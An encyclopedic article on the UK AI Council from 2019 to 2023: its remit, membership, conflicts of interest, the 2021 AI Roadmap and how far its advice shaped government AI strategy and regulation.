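# The UK AI Council, 2019–2023: its record and influence

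## Origins, remit and membership, 2017–2020

The UK AI Council was a committee of about twenty experts that advised the British government on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 until June 2023. Its members were volunteers, mostly from companies and universities. They are best known for the AI Roadmap of January 2021, in which they urged ministers to write a national AI strategy. Ministers published one that September.

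It is harder to say how much the Council mattered. In *AI Council* (2023), a short news notice published after the Council's last meeting, the UK government credited it with a "key role" in the strategy and in the AI regulation white paper, a March 2023 proposal that existing regulators apply common principles to AI without a new law. But ministers were setting up a wider group of advisers instead of renewing the Council, as Carter reported in *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*. Much of the difficulty is in showing that a policy happened because of the Council's advice and not merely after it. This is hard with any advisory committee, and the way ministers set up the Council made it harder.

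### From review to committee

The idea for the council came from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive. In October 2017 they published a review of the UK's AI industry, which Theresa May's government had requested. One of its recommendations was that ministers should work with industry and experts on an AI council "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK".

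Ministers took it up six months later in the UK government's *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018, a package of up to £950 million from government, industry and universities. They presented the deal as their response to the review, and Hall and Pesenti co-signed the foreword, so attribution is easy in this one case. Giving evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Hall said that the review had "effectively led to" both the national strategy and the Council. The documents support at least her claim about the Council.

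The deal created two other bodies alongside the Council. The Office for AI was a civil service unit responsible for carrying out the deal and the government's wider AI strategy. The government's business department ran it jointly with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). They shared AI policy until February 2023, when the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took it over. The other body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, advised on the safe and ethical use of data and AI.

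Ministers first planned a stronger Council than the one they got. In the Sector Deal they wrote that it would "oversee and drive the implementation of the deal", and that the Office for AI would report to it regularly. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that it would have "minister representation". In June 2018 the government named the chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, which gave businesses access to AI experts. She also ran CogX, a large AI event. The government's announcement, *World-leading expert Demis Hassabis to advise new Government Office for Artificial Intelligence*, described the Council as "a new industry body" whose task was to increase growth in the AI sector and promote adoption in other sectors. The trade association techUK was pleased, as it had "long called for industry to be deeply engaged" in the government's AI strategy.

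The Council was originally due to meet by the middle of 2018, but ministers did not announce its members until 16 May 2019, in the UK government's *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK’s artificial intelligence*. By then they were calling it an "independent expert committee", and its role had been reduced to giving advice and "high-level leadership", without the duty to oversee the Sector Deal. The Office for AI took the Council's minutes instead of reporting to it as originally planned.

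### What a non-statutory committee could do

The Council was "non-statutory". No Act of Parliament had created it, so ministers could rewrite its role or close it without asking Parliament. The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* gave it no power to demand information or to block anything, and set out no budget. The two secretaries of state chose the chair and then, with her, invited the members. Members could serve terms of up to three years, normally for no more than two terms. They were expected to commit about two days a quarter, including a half-day meeting.

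Ministers accepted one obligation, which was that the relevant departments would respond to any Council recommendation by the Council's next meeting. Nothing in the terms required ministers to follow the advice. The UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints a Lords committee's statement that "the Government must make sure it is listening to the Council's advice". Peers also wanted the Council to identify the industries most at risk as AI changed the job market. Ministers answered with a list of retraining schemes and did not give the Council that task.

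The Council's working arrangements matter more than its lack of powers for tracing its influence. Civil servants from the Office for AI served as its secretariat and advised it on its annual priorities. The terms also required the Council to keep them informed of "likely findings, recommendations or advice" while a project was still under way. This was sensible because officials who know what is coming can prepare a useful reply. But the same officials worked on government AI policy. When a Council recommendation later matched a government decision, the idea could have come from the Council or from officials, or they could have developed it together.

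### Advice and promotion

The official aims mixed advice with advocacy. On its membership page, the UK government's *AI Council*, the government wrote that the Council "works to support the growth of AI in the UK" and to promote its adoption in business and society. It was also to advise the Office for AI on priorities, share research expertise and look ahead to new technologies. Its work had three main areas of focus:

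- public understanding of AI, including "tackling negative perceptions", so that businesses and society would have more confidence in the technology;
- skills, including the diversity of the people who study AI and work in it;
- "safe, fair, legal and ethical" ways of sharing data.

The first of these is a communications brief, and it started from the assumption that people's doubts about AI were a problem to reduce. A committee with that brief could still warn the public about real dangers, and the terms of reference did refer to "responsible adoption". The remit also included raising the profile of the AI and Data Grand Challenge, one of four themes in the government's industrial strategy. Goldstaub held a second government title, AI Business Champion, and said on her appointment that she was "passionate about championing the rapid and responsible adoption" of AI.

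Ministers had asked the Council's members to promote AI, so it would be unfair to fault them for doing so and odd to treat their enthusiasm as a neutral assessment. The government had given the more cautious work, on ethics and safe use, mainly to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

### Who sat on it

Accounts differ on the number of founding members. The announcement listed 21 people joining the Council and introduced Goldstaub separately as chair, making 22. Working from that announcement, Research Professional News reported a "21-strong membership", while DataIQ, a trade publication, counted 22. A government brochure from later that year, the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), has 21 names including the chair because it omits Máire O'Neill of Queen's University Belfast. By January 2021, the membership list in the UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap* had 20 names. Alice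 Webb of the BBC and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, were no longer on it.

Three more members, including Chris Bishop of Microsoft, had left by the time of the final list. Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind had joined, leaving the council with 19 members.

The phrase "industry body" and names such as Microsoft, Mastercard and Ocado suggest that the Council may have been industry-heavy. This is an inference from the documents, and no critic cited here makes the claim. The closest is Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former Council member, who told the Business and Trade Committee in 2026 that "the advice in DSIT is dominated by people with supply-side interests", meaning those with AI infrastructure to sell. However, he was talking about the department in 2026, not the Council. The inference can be checked by counting how many members came from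 industry.

The table puts each member in one group, based on the main organisation listed beside their name. Where a list gives only a former post, the group is based on that post. Government titles such as "Champion" are ignored in the grouping.

| Main affiliation | May 2019 | January 2021 | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and start-ups | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Universities and research institutes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
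| Public bodies | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Philanthropic funder | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 19 |

Some of these placings are debatable. Lawrence counts as an academic throughout, but in 2019 he was both a professor at Sheffield and a director of machine learning at Amazon. Bishop ran Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory and held a chair at Edinburgh. Kriti Sharma's AI for Good is in the company row but could reasonably go elsewhere. Paul Clarke had left Ocado by the final list, which places him at the Robotics Growth Partnership, but he stays with the companies here because of his years as Ocado's technology chief. Without him, the companies' final total would be six. Hall's entry omits another relevant post, chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. She took up that post in June 2020, according to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall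 appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020).

None of these choices gives companies a majority. Their share is highest, at ten of 22 members, if Lawrence is counted as a company member in 2019. The AI Council (2019) recorded 16 members at its September meeting that year, six from companies and six from universities.

A head count leaves out Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who was never a member but advised the Office for AI directly. DeepMind therefore had direct contact with the council's secretariat as well as a member on the council. More tellingly, none of the three lists includes anyone from a trade union, a consumer body or a rights group. In 2019 ministers announced that leaders from "data privacy organisations" had joined, yet no such organisation appears among the members' affiliations. The closest were Patricia Hodgson, a board member of the government's own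 Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and Martin Tisné of Luminate, the philanthropic funder.

In October 2019 the Council invited volunteers from outside its membership to contribute to its working groups. The AI Council (2019) reported that December that over 500 individuals and organisations had responded; the Roadmap gives the figure as more than 450 people. The Roadmap also thanks 32 outside contributors by name. They include the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute and an official from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, but again nobody from a union or a consumer body. For a committee concerned with skills and public trust, that absence seems a bigger problem than any surplus of executives.

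### Conflicts of interest

Members had to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, the standard code for people in British public office, which requires them to declare and resolve any interests. The terms of reference also barred them from using the Council to promote their own interests or those of connected organisations. Published meeting summaries would not attribute remarks to individuals unless a conflict of interest needed recording.

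Marc Warner, a member from 2019 until the Council ended, was chief executive of Faculty, an AI consultancy. In the 2019 brochure that names Warner as a member, the UK government also reported that it had worked with Faculty on a review of AI in the public sector. The brochure gives no dates for that work, which may have finished before Warner joined, and nothing in it suggests that the Council had a say in choosing the firm.

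The second case concerns Adrian Smith, who was chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, when the Council recommended in its Roadmap that the institute receive "assured long term public sector funding". There were reasonable grounds for that advice, and a committee on British AI could hardly have ignored the institute, but Smith's interest was as direct as any company founder's. Sorting members into "industry" and "academia" can hide such interests, because universities and institutes also compete for public money.

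The government's standing answer was that members "represent themselves as individuals, and not explicitly as affiliates of their organisations". Members speaking for themselves could still have an interest through their organisations, which is presumably why the rules also asked for declarations. The government did not consistently treat members as individuals. Its 2019 announcement called several of them "representatives" and listed an employer or institution beside almost every name.

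### The COVID-19 claim

In its 2023 notice, the UK government wrote that the Council had, in its first year, supported the early response to COVID-19 by "highlighting the immediate needs of the AI startup ecosystem". The government also said that the Council had helped to gather information quickly, and that this had "shaped government support for the tech sector".

The first half is easy to believe. Goldstaub, Warner and Priya Lakhani of the education company CENTURY Tech ran young technology firms, and Alice Bentinck had co-founded Entrepreneur First. In the spring of 2020, people in those jobs would have known which start-ups were running out of cash, and they already had a route to officials.

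The notice doesn't give enough evidence for the second half of the claim, that this information changed what the government did. Ministers asserted it without naming a scheme or giving an example of a decision that the Council altered. They were also writing three years after the event, in a notice thanking departing members. An earlier official list, the UK government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021), mentions the Council's creation and its Roadmap but no pandemic work, though the omission proves little because the list was about the Sector Deal. Better evidence that the Council shaped pandemic support would be a record from 2020 of what members told officials, along with a support scheme whose terms then changed to match.

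## The AI Roadmap and what government did with it, from 2021

The UK AI Council published its Roadmap on 6 January 2021, about twenty months after ministers announced the Council's members. The Council said the report reflected its own views and those of more than 100 other experts. The named contributors include people who worked for the state, such as Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Ottoline Leyser, chief executive of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Some recommendations may therefore have started inside government.

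The AI Roadmap advised ministers to "double down" on the AI investments the government had already made, and to prepare for disruption and plan for the next 10 to 50 years. Most of the Roadmap follows the first recommendation and builds on the 2017 review by Hall and Pesenti. The members wrote that they were pointing in new directions only "in a small number of important areas", and those mostly concerned how to govern AI.

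### Sixteen recommendations

The Council grouped its recommendations under four themes:

- Research, development and innovation (three recommendations): raise public investment and attract talent from abroad, give the Alan Turing Institute secure funding and a regional presence, and use AI in "moonshots", meaning ambitious research programmes with a high risk of failure.
- Skills and diversity (three): run a ten-year programme of advanced AI training, track the diversity of the people in the field, and teach everyone the basics of AI and data.
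- Data, infrastructure and public trust (four): make data easier to share safely, lead on standards for governing data, open automated decisions to public scrutiny, and decide where the UK stands in relation to other AI nations.
- Adoption (six): make buyers more confident, support start-ups, improve public sector purchasing, and apply AI to carbon emissions, defence and healthcare.

It is hard to say whether ministers delivered most of the Roadmap's recommendations. One of them, "Make diversity and inclusion a priority", is so broad that almost any government could claim to have met it. Only one recommendation contains a target figure, the ten-year length of the training programme. None has a deadline, a cost or a named official responsible for it.

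The Council wanted ministers to set the priorities and the timetable, and wrote that the Roadmap was neither a draft strategy nor an instruction manual. Leaving these decisions to ministers was reasonable for a committee with no budget, but it also meant that they could present almost any later spending on AI as a response to the Roadmap.

The body of the report has more specific requests. A request would be strong evidence of the Council's influence if only the Council had made it, the government credited the Council, and ministers delivered it. None of the requests examined below clearly meets all three conditions.

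### The national strategy

The Council's main request was for a national AI strategy that would increase investment "for a decade and beyond". On 12 March 2021, Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, committed to publishing one (Gupta, Ganapini and colleagues, 2022). It appeared on 22 September, less than nine months after the Roadmap. The *National AI Strategy* (UK Government, 2021) says the Council played a "central role" in gathering evidence for it.

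A House of Lords committee had already made a similar request. On 18 December 2020, 19 days before the Roadmap came out, it called for better coordination of AI policy, as announced in UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). It wanted a new Cabinet committee whose first task would be to commission a five-year AI strategy. The two reports were not fully independent. The Council thanked Lord Clement-Jones among its contributors, and he later opened the debate on the Lords report, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022).

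Two details favour the Council, though neither settles the matter. When the UK government replied to the peers in February 2021, it answered their call for a strategy by pointing to the Roadmap, whose recommendations it was "currently considering". The strategy also covered ten years, which is closer to the Council's request than to the peers'. But ministers had good reason to cite their own advisers instead of a parliamentary committee that was accusing them of complacency. They could also draw on foreign examples. The Council itself noted that Germany had committed €3.1 billion to a national AI strategy and France €1.5 billion.

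The Office for AI, which published the strategy and its praise for the Council, was also the Council's secretariat. Gupta and colleagues include an outside view that the strategy "owes enormously" to the Council's recommendations, but their main evidence is the government's acknowledgement. The Council probably helped to bring the strategy forward and gave officials evidence and support from the AI sector. It is much less certain that the government would have had no strategy without the Council.

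Some of that evidence came from a 2021 survey of the AI sector, which the Council ran with the Alan Turing Institute. The UK Government used three of its results in the strategy:

- 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent in the UK.
- Only 18% thought that the current workforce had enough AI training available.
- 72% agreed that the government should take steps to increase "buyer confidence and AI capability".

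The last result repeats the wording of the Roadmap's eleventh recommendation. It shows that people in the AI sector agreed with the Council, but many of them stood to gain if buyers became more confident.

Ministers also cited the Roadmap on getting children interested in AI, the shortage of later-stage funding for AI companies, and the use of AI against climate change. These specific citations are better evidence than the general thanks that the Roadmap influenced the content, though the resulting commitments were modest. On funding, for example, ministers promised to study the problem and report in autumn 2022.

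### Eight requests and their outcomes

Much of the evidence on delivery comes from the AI Action Plan, a July 2022 follow-up to the strategy, published as part of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022). The table below covers eight requests that are specific enough to check. Its last column records what the government put in place, which may differ from what it achieved. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar et al., 2026) draws the same distinction when comparing countries' policies on paper.

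| Request | Earlier request or scheme | Council credited? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | Lords committee, December 2020 | Yes | Published in September 2021 |
| Five to ten times as many postgraduate AI places | 2017 review, on a smaller scale | Not for this target | Some expansion, far below the target on the 2022 figures |
| Secure funding and national reach for the Turing | 2017 review, on its national role | Not specifically | More money, then pressure to focus on defence and security |
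| Online academy for AI | Free online Skills Toolkit, 2020 | No | No academy as proposed, but free online AI courses |
| Public Interest Data Bill | National Data Strategy, 2020, on transparency | No | No such bill, though other measures cover parts of it |
| Legal models for sharing data | 2017 review | Yes | Report published and further research funded |
| Tax relief for retraining staff | Unclear | No | The 2022 plan extended relief to data and cloud computing instead |
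| Later-stage funding for AI companies | British Business Bank funding, 2019 | Yes | Still a government aim |

The Council did some of the work on data sharing itself. Its data working group led a project with the Ada Lovelace Institute on the legal forms organisations could use to look after data on other people's behalf. They examined data trusts, in which independent trustees manage the data, as well as data cooperatives and ordinary company or contract arrangements. The UK Government cited this work in the strategy and promised a policy framework to support data intermediaries. The Council was developing an existing proposal, since the idea of data trusts went back to the 2017 review and the Open Data Institute had already run pilots.

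The Council wanted the government to extend tax relief for research and development to the cost of retraining staff. The Treasury instead extended it to data and cloud computing costs. This helps companies that build AI and fits the Council's separate request for start-ups to have better access to computing, but it does not help employees whose jobs are changing.

The later-stage funding problem that the Council described, with AI companies struggling to grow under British ownership, has not gone away. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), ministers again promised to "scale up home grown AI firms".

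### Training: postgraduate places and the online academy

The Council wrote that unmet demand would justify five to ten times as many postgraduate places as in the 2017 review, but it didn't give the starting number or say when the increase should happen. The schemes running in 2021 offer a rough baseline. The government was paying up to £100 million for 16 doctoral centres to train 1,000 PhD students over five years. It was also supporting 2,500 places, with up to 1,000 scholarships, on conversion courses, which are master's degrees for people moving into AI from other subjects. On that baseline, the Council was asking for at least 5,000 PhD students and 12,500 conversion places.

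In July 2022 the UK Government reported funding for up to 2,000 more scholarships, twice as many as in the first round, and £117 million for the doctoral centres, only 17% more than the earlier sum before adjusting for inflation. Scholarships help students take up places but do not necessarily create them. The funding continued existing policy with some growth, well short of a fivefold rise.

The conversion courses do seem to have reached a wider range of people, which the Council also wanted. Of the more than 1,200 students who enrolled in the first year, over 40% were women and a quarter were Black. But the government had announced the programme before the Roadmap, so the Council's 2021 advice can't explain those results. The same is true of the Turing AI Fellowships for leading researchers, which the Council asked ministers to expand. The scheme has continued after the Council ended, and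 UKRI announced 20 more fellows in autumn 2026.

The Council's online academy, a newer idea, would have offered accredited beginners' courses, material for teachers and support for local public discussion about AI. Ministers did not take it up. They already had the Skills Toolkit, a set of free online courses, and in the strategy they offered Skills Bootcamps of up to 16 weeks that led to a job interview.

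The closest match came in June 2025, when ministers and technology companies announced a plan to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. In January 2026 they raised the target to 10 million and opened free online courses to all adults. The scheme is mainly meant to help people use AI at work, while the Council had also wanted people to know "what questions to ask, what risks to look out for". It is hard to credit the Council with the scheme, because a different party was in power and the Council had closed two years before the first announcement.

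### The Alan Turing Institute

The Council wanted the institute, whose chief executive was then a Council member, to have assured long-term public funding. It also wanted the institute to work across the country, because the original membership model left out good research teams elsewhere. One suggestion was to make it the headquarters of a network of regional centres.

At first ministers moved in that direction. They made the institute the hub of a planned national research programme, and in July 2022 they reported that UKRI was increasing its investment. But in UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, an expert panel still stressed the need for sustained core funding. The panel also found that some academics thought the institute was "not representative of the whole community", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for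 purpose’*. Both of the Council's concerns therefore remained, even though the government had just announced another £100 million. The reviewers also warned that financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money. The Council had asked for secure funding without attaching any conditions about financial oversight.

The funding soon looked less secure. In 2025 staff alleged that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had threatened to withdraw it unless the institute did more defence research. The institute agreed to do more that August, Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The next review, described in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, found good science but judged value for money and strategic alignment "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission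 centred on national resilience, security and defence.

By 30 November 2026, reviewers had found the institute to be on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). It still has public money, but it is becoming a more specialised body than the broad national champion the Council had in mind.

### Public scrutiny of automated decisions

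The Council made its boldest proposal in the body of the AI Roadmap, outside the list of 16 recommendations. In the ninth recommendation, the Council asked only for "ways to enable public scrutiny" of automated decisions. Further into the report, the members suggested that a Public Interest Data Bill could combine clear transparency about those decisions, a right for the public to give meaningful input, and enforceable sanctions. They argued that companies make money from data about whole groups of people, while the law mostly deals with harm to individuals, and that asking each person for consent would not be enough to close that gap.

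No government has introduced the bill. On transparency, officials published a standard for public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms, and had completed the first pilots by July 2022. It is not clear that the Council prompted this. In the strategy, ministers traced the standard to their National Data Strategy of September 2020, which came out before the Roadmap, and also cited a separate commission on race that had called for a mandatory duty. Ministers later required central departments to use the standard, but through policy, not law.

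The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people the right to obtain information about any significant decision a computer alone makes about them, to contest it and to ask for a human to intervene. The data protection regulator can penalise organisations that break these rules. However, the Act also lets organisations make such automated decisions in more circumstances than before.

Together, the standard and the Act partly cover the Council's first and third points. They largely omit the second, that the public should take part in assessing the impact of these systems. A right to challenge a decision about oneself does not give the public that role.

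### The missing updates

In the strategy, ministers promised to publish "detailed and measurable plans" by the end of 2021, followed by regular quantitative indicators of progress. Tom Rodden, then chief scientific adviser at DCMS, said in slides that the plan would include the level of investment in AI. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2022, was mainly a list of what departments had done or were about to do. Ministers said they would update it every year and develop "appropriate metrics".

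The government does not seem to have published the yearly updates. In September 2026 the official page for the action plan, part of the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), still listed only the original edition. From 2023 DSIT did publish some of the promised data, in studies that estimated the AI sector's revenue and its number of companies and jobs. These studies help track the industry's growth, but they can't show whether the strategy, let alone the Roadmap, caused it.

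A later government showed that closer tracking was possible. In January 2025 it launched a separate plan with 50 actions. A year later, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reported that the government had met 38 of them. The count is the government's own, but outsiders can check it against a published dashboard that covers each action.

### Growth and scrutiny

The Roadmap can be criticised as mainly a case for growing the AI industry, though this is unsurprising given the UK AI Council's promotional remit. Its second sentence states that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% in 2030. The figure came from a 2017 report by PwC, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. The Council gave no range and didn't explain the assumptions behind the figure, and a forecast from before the pandemic was weak support for such a large claim. The Roadmap also makes more recommendations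 on adoption than on any other theme, and proposes a marketing campaign to attract product managers from abroad.

The criticism overlooks much of what the members said. Citing a United Nations expert, they warned that automating public services puts the human rights of "the poorest and most vulnerable" especially at risk. They wanted independent ethics committees to consider such projects, and said the public sector should use AI "only where absolutely appropriate". They also asked for regulators able to deal with AI's effects in areas such as labour and environmental law. And they suggested new sanctions, which a simple industry lobby would have had little reason to do.

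Still, the Council often valued public trust because adoption depended on it. It also put its strongest safeguards where a busy minister might miss them. In its recommendation on public sector AI, the Council asked for investment and "intelligent procurement", but its warning about the poorest comes much later, in the body of the report.

Ministers mostly took up the proposals for growth. They paid for more scholarships, fellowships and doctoral training, and they cited the Roadmap by name on three subjects, all about developing or using AI. These measures cost money but placed few new duties on anyone, and many extended schemes that officials were already running. The scrutiny proposals would have needed legislation and bound government departments as well as companies. By July 2022 ministers had nonetheless published a plan for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, and a public research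 council had launched an £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation with the Ada Lovelace Institute. Neither gave the public a right to be heard or created a penalty for organisations that refused to listen.

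## Meetings and their published record, 2021–2023

The Council published its Roadmap, so anyone can compare it with what ministers did. It gave much of its other advice privately, in meetings, small groups and comments on draft policies. The main evidence for that advice is a series of short minutes, which record the Council's discussions more fully than their effect.

### How the meetings ran

The Council kept close to its quarterly schedule at first, with minutes for nine meetings between September 2019 and September 2021. There are minutes for only four more in the next 21 months, with two gaps of about seven months. The Council may have met more often, since GOV.UK, the government's website, may not hold minutes for every meeting. From 2021 onwards, the seven meetings with minutes lasted between one and three hours each, 14 hours in total.

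An official usually presented a policy, and members then commented or asked questions. In May 2021 the AI Council (2021) covered five items in 90 minutes, which can't have left much time for debate. The items included the National AI Strategy, a separate innovation strategy and the government's plans for identifying important new technologies early.

Some comments were still quite specific. In April 2022, members suggested that the AI Action Plan should explain its choice of indicators, highlight areas such as education and become a "living document". Ministers later promised yearly updates, which is consistent with the last suggestion.

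Officials also used the meetings for publicity. Ahead of a new law on investment and national security, they asked members to tell their contacts about it and gave them a toolkit of "key messages and graphics", according to the September minutes of the AI Council (2021).

Between meetings, members led round tables in spring 2021 to help officials with the national strategy. By September they had also surveyed the AI sector, met AI specialists in Wales and commented on the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy. The chair reported that they had also given input on the standard for public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms. The Council therefore seems to have contributed to that standard, although ministers attributed it to other sources and the input does not appear in the minutes.

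In April 2022 the chair summarised an informal meeting held earlier that month, but there appear to be no minutes of it. The AI Council published minutes of an informal workshop in December 2019, so informality alone doesn't explain their absence.

Under the terms of reference, ministers from both sponsoring departments were to attend at least once a year. Oliver Dowden attended in March 2021, and the next minister on any attendance list is Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, in April 2023. Members could reach ministers in other ways, and the terms provided for the chair to see the secretaries of state annually. But on this evidence the Council mostly talked to civil servants for two years, including the months when officials were preparing the AI regulation white paper.

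Departments were also meant to answer recommendations by the next meeting. At the first meeting after the Roadmap, Dowden told members there would be a national AI strategy. The AI Council's March minutes (2021) date that announcement to 11 March, a day earlier than Gupta and colleagues do. Neither the March nor the May minutes record a reply to each of the Roadmap's 16 recommendations.

### What the government published

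At least 13 sets of minutes are on GOV.UK. Each has an attendance list, an agenda and a few lines on each item, and nearly all of them credit opinions only to "members", which could mean two people or everyone in the meeting. The December minutes (AI Council, 2020) name David Lane and Wendy Hall, but only as presenters. Attendance varied a lot, with 19 of 21 members present in May 2021 and 11 of 20 in April 2022.

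The Office for AI wrote the minutes, and its own policies were often on the agenda. The minutes record little disagreement, and civil servants had little reason to dwell on it. Nothing suggests that the minutes are inaccurate.

It is not clear when the first minutes, for September 2019, went online. The identifiers in the files' web addresses give a rough idea of how long later minutes took to appear: at least three months for the March 2020 meeting, four weeks for March 2021, nearly eight weeks for April 2022 and one week for April 2023.

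The government released much less of the Council's other paperwork. In the terms of reference, the UK government promised a "presumption of openness and transparency", with relevant papers online "where possible and practical". But it lists only three reports on the Council's official page, which are the Roadmap, the 2021 survey and the study of legal models for sharing data. In September 2019 the AI Council said that two documents on how it would operate, the terms of reference and one on "Ways of Working", would go online. The second does not seem to have appeared, and nor does an officials' paper on the future of AI in the UK that the AI Council (2020) discussed in March 2020.

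The published record has a bigger gap in written advice. In June 2020 the AI Council (2020) noted that the Office for AI had sent in comments on the government's research and development strategy "on behalf of the AI Council". Without the document, there is no way to tell whether those comments were the members' own views or officials' views with the Council's name on them.

The Council published one account of its work between meetings, a one-page note titled *Covid-19* (2020). In it, members reported that they had met weekly from the end of March that year and advised on access to finance for start-ups. The note supports part of the government's later claim about the pandemic, though it only lists topics.

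In September 2022 the AI Council (2022) agreed to issue a note on how best to deliver the next steps of the National AI Strategy and where to focus in the coming year. The note is not among the reports on the Council's page and does not seem to have appeared elsewhere. Members may have sent it to officials privately or never finished it. With the note, readers could see what the Council wanted nearly two years after the Roadmap and check whether ministers then did it.

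### Interests

The Council's page has no register of members' interests, and none of the 13 sets of minutes records a declaration. Given some of the agenda items, it would be surprising if no conflict ever needed recording.

In September 2021, officials described a coming consultation on copyright, including the use of copyrighted material to train AI systems. Members gave their first views and agreed to host an event about the consultation. Lila Ibrahim attended the meeting, and her company, DeepMind, had a stake in the rules. The minutes do not show whether she spoke or whether anyone mentioned that stake.

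According to the attendance lists, Adrian Smith of the Alan Turing Institute missed two meetings where he might have had a conflict of interest. In September 2020 members backed a bigger national role for the institute, and in September 2022 officials discussed its funding.

Other advisers have worked under tighter rules. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the prime minister, keeps a register of members' interests. Members must withdraw from a discussion if they have a conflict of interest.

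### The AI regulation white paper

The minutes cover the white paper both before and after publication, which makes it a good test of how far they can show influence.

The AI Council (2022) discussed the government's early thinking on AI regulation at a one-hour meeting on 28 April, which also covered the AI Action Plan. Officials asked for views on the scope of their approach and on how to make regulation more coherent. Members supported the direction. They wanted regulation to encourage innovation and to fit with other digital rules, such as those on data protection. They also thought regulators would need to coordinate, because several had an interest in AI and their responsibilities were likely to overlap.

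In September, officials told the Council that respondents to their early proposals wanted to know how regulators would coordinate, how the approach would work without a new law, and how it would fit with other countries' rules. Members again backed the approach but asked for more clarity on measuring risk. They said regulators needed the right "powers, tools and capabilities" and stressed diversity in the AI workforce as a way to reduce bias.

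The white paper came out in March 2023. The table compares the members' main points with what followed, as far as the Council's 2023 minutes show it.

| Members' point in 2022 | Who else raised it | Position by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between regulators | Other respondents, according to officials | White paper proposed central functions to support regulators |
| How to measure risk | Nobody else in the minutes | Government was consulting on a risk framework for all sectors |
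| Regulators' powers and skills | The Turing Institute presented a report on regulators' capacity | No new AI law, and officials were still asking about capabilities |
| International engagement | Other respondents, on fitting with foreign rules | Still under discussion |
| Workforce diversity | Nobody else in the minutes | Absent from later discussions of regulation |

The Council's advice matches the white paper most clearly on coordination, but this is weak evidence of influence. Members mentioned coordination in April, in a discussion that officials had opened by asking about coherence, and may have helped to put it on the agenda. But before members raised it again that September, officials had told them that other people were asking about it.

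The question about risk is more promising because it was not among the three themes that officials listed. In April 2023 the AI Council (2023) heard that the government was consulting on a risk framework, which at least fits with members having asked for one. But this is a fairly obvious idea for anyone writing rules about risky technology, and officials may already have had it.

There are also no minutes for the seven months between the September 2022 and April 2023 meetings, when officials were finishing the white paper and minutes would be most useful. Showing that the Council changed the white paper would require drafts from before and after members commented, or at least the comments themselves.

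Ministers' statements are good evidence that the Council contributed to the white paper but poor evidence of how much, because none includes an example. At the April 2023 meeting Camrose thanked members for their "input" to it. In July the UK government claimed a "key role" for the Council. Three months later the technology minister Paul Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, told Parliament only that the Council had "advised" on the white paper.

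The Council's advice was not much more visible after the white paper was published. Officials put some of their consultation questions to members in April 2023, and the chair agreed to discuss these with a smaller group. No account of that group's views seems to be public. At the last meeting, in June, the AI Council (2023) recorded only that members' confidence in regulators' ability to keep pace "varies", without saying which regulators worried them.

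The day before that last meeting, the Office for AI had also discussed the regulatory framework with the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023). The board's interim chair was Neil Lawrence, a member of the Council. If officials then acted on something Lawrence said, even they would have found it hard to credit one committee and not the other.

### Confidentiality

There were good reasons to keep some of the Council's discussions private. In September 2021 officials briefed members on the National AI Strategy about two weeks before publication, which they could hardly have done in public. Members could also speak more candidly if their comments were not attributed to them. A company executive may hesitate to criticise a minister whose department regulates the company, and academics often depend on public research money.

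Some subjects were inherently sensitive. In September 2020, for example, officials showed the Council a method for assessing the risks of AI with both civilian and military uses, and invited members to join a steering group on it (AI Council, 2020). The Council's rules on openness and unattributed summaries were not unusual, as the Welsh Government uses almost the same wording for its own AI advisory group.

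But most of these reasons applied only until the white paper was published. After that, the government no longer had to keep the draft confidential, and it could have published the Council's comments without naming anyone. Members could also have spoken candidly with a public register of interests in place, since it would have shown which members had a stake in a subject without revealing what they said about it.

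Confidentiality was therefore reasonable for drafts and for who said what. The lack of a register is much harder to justify, as is the silence about advice on policies that ministers had already published. That silence hurt the Council, since members who did change a policy have no public record to point to.

### A later panel

The Responsible AI Advisory Panel, a newer committee, advises the Government Digital Service (GDS), the part of DSIT that works on digital public services. The panel has a wider membership than the Council had but a narrower subject, the responsible use of AI in the public sector. GDS lists a chair and 14 external members, including people from the Trades Union Congress, the parents' website Mumsnet and Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data. Lawrence is a member of this panel too.

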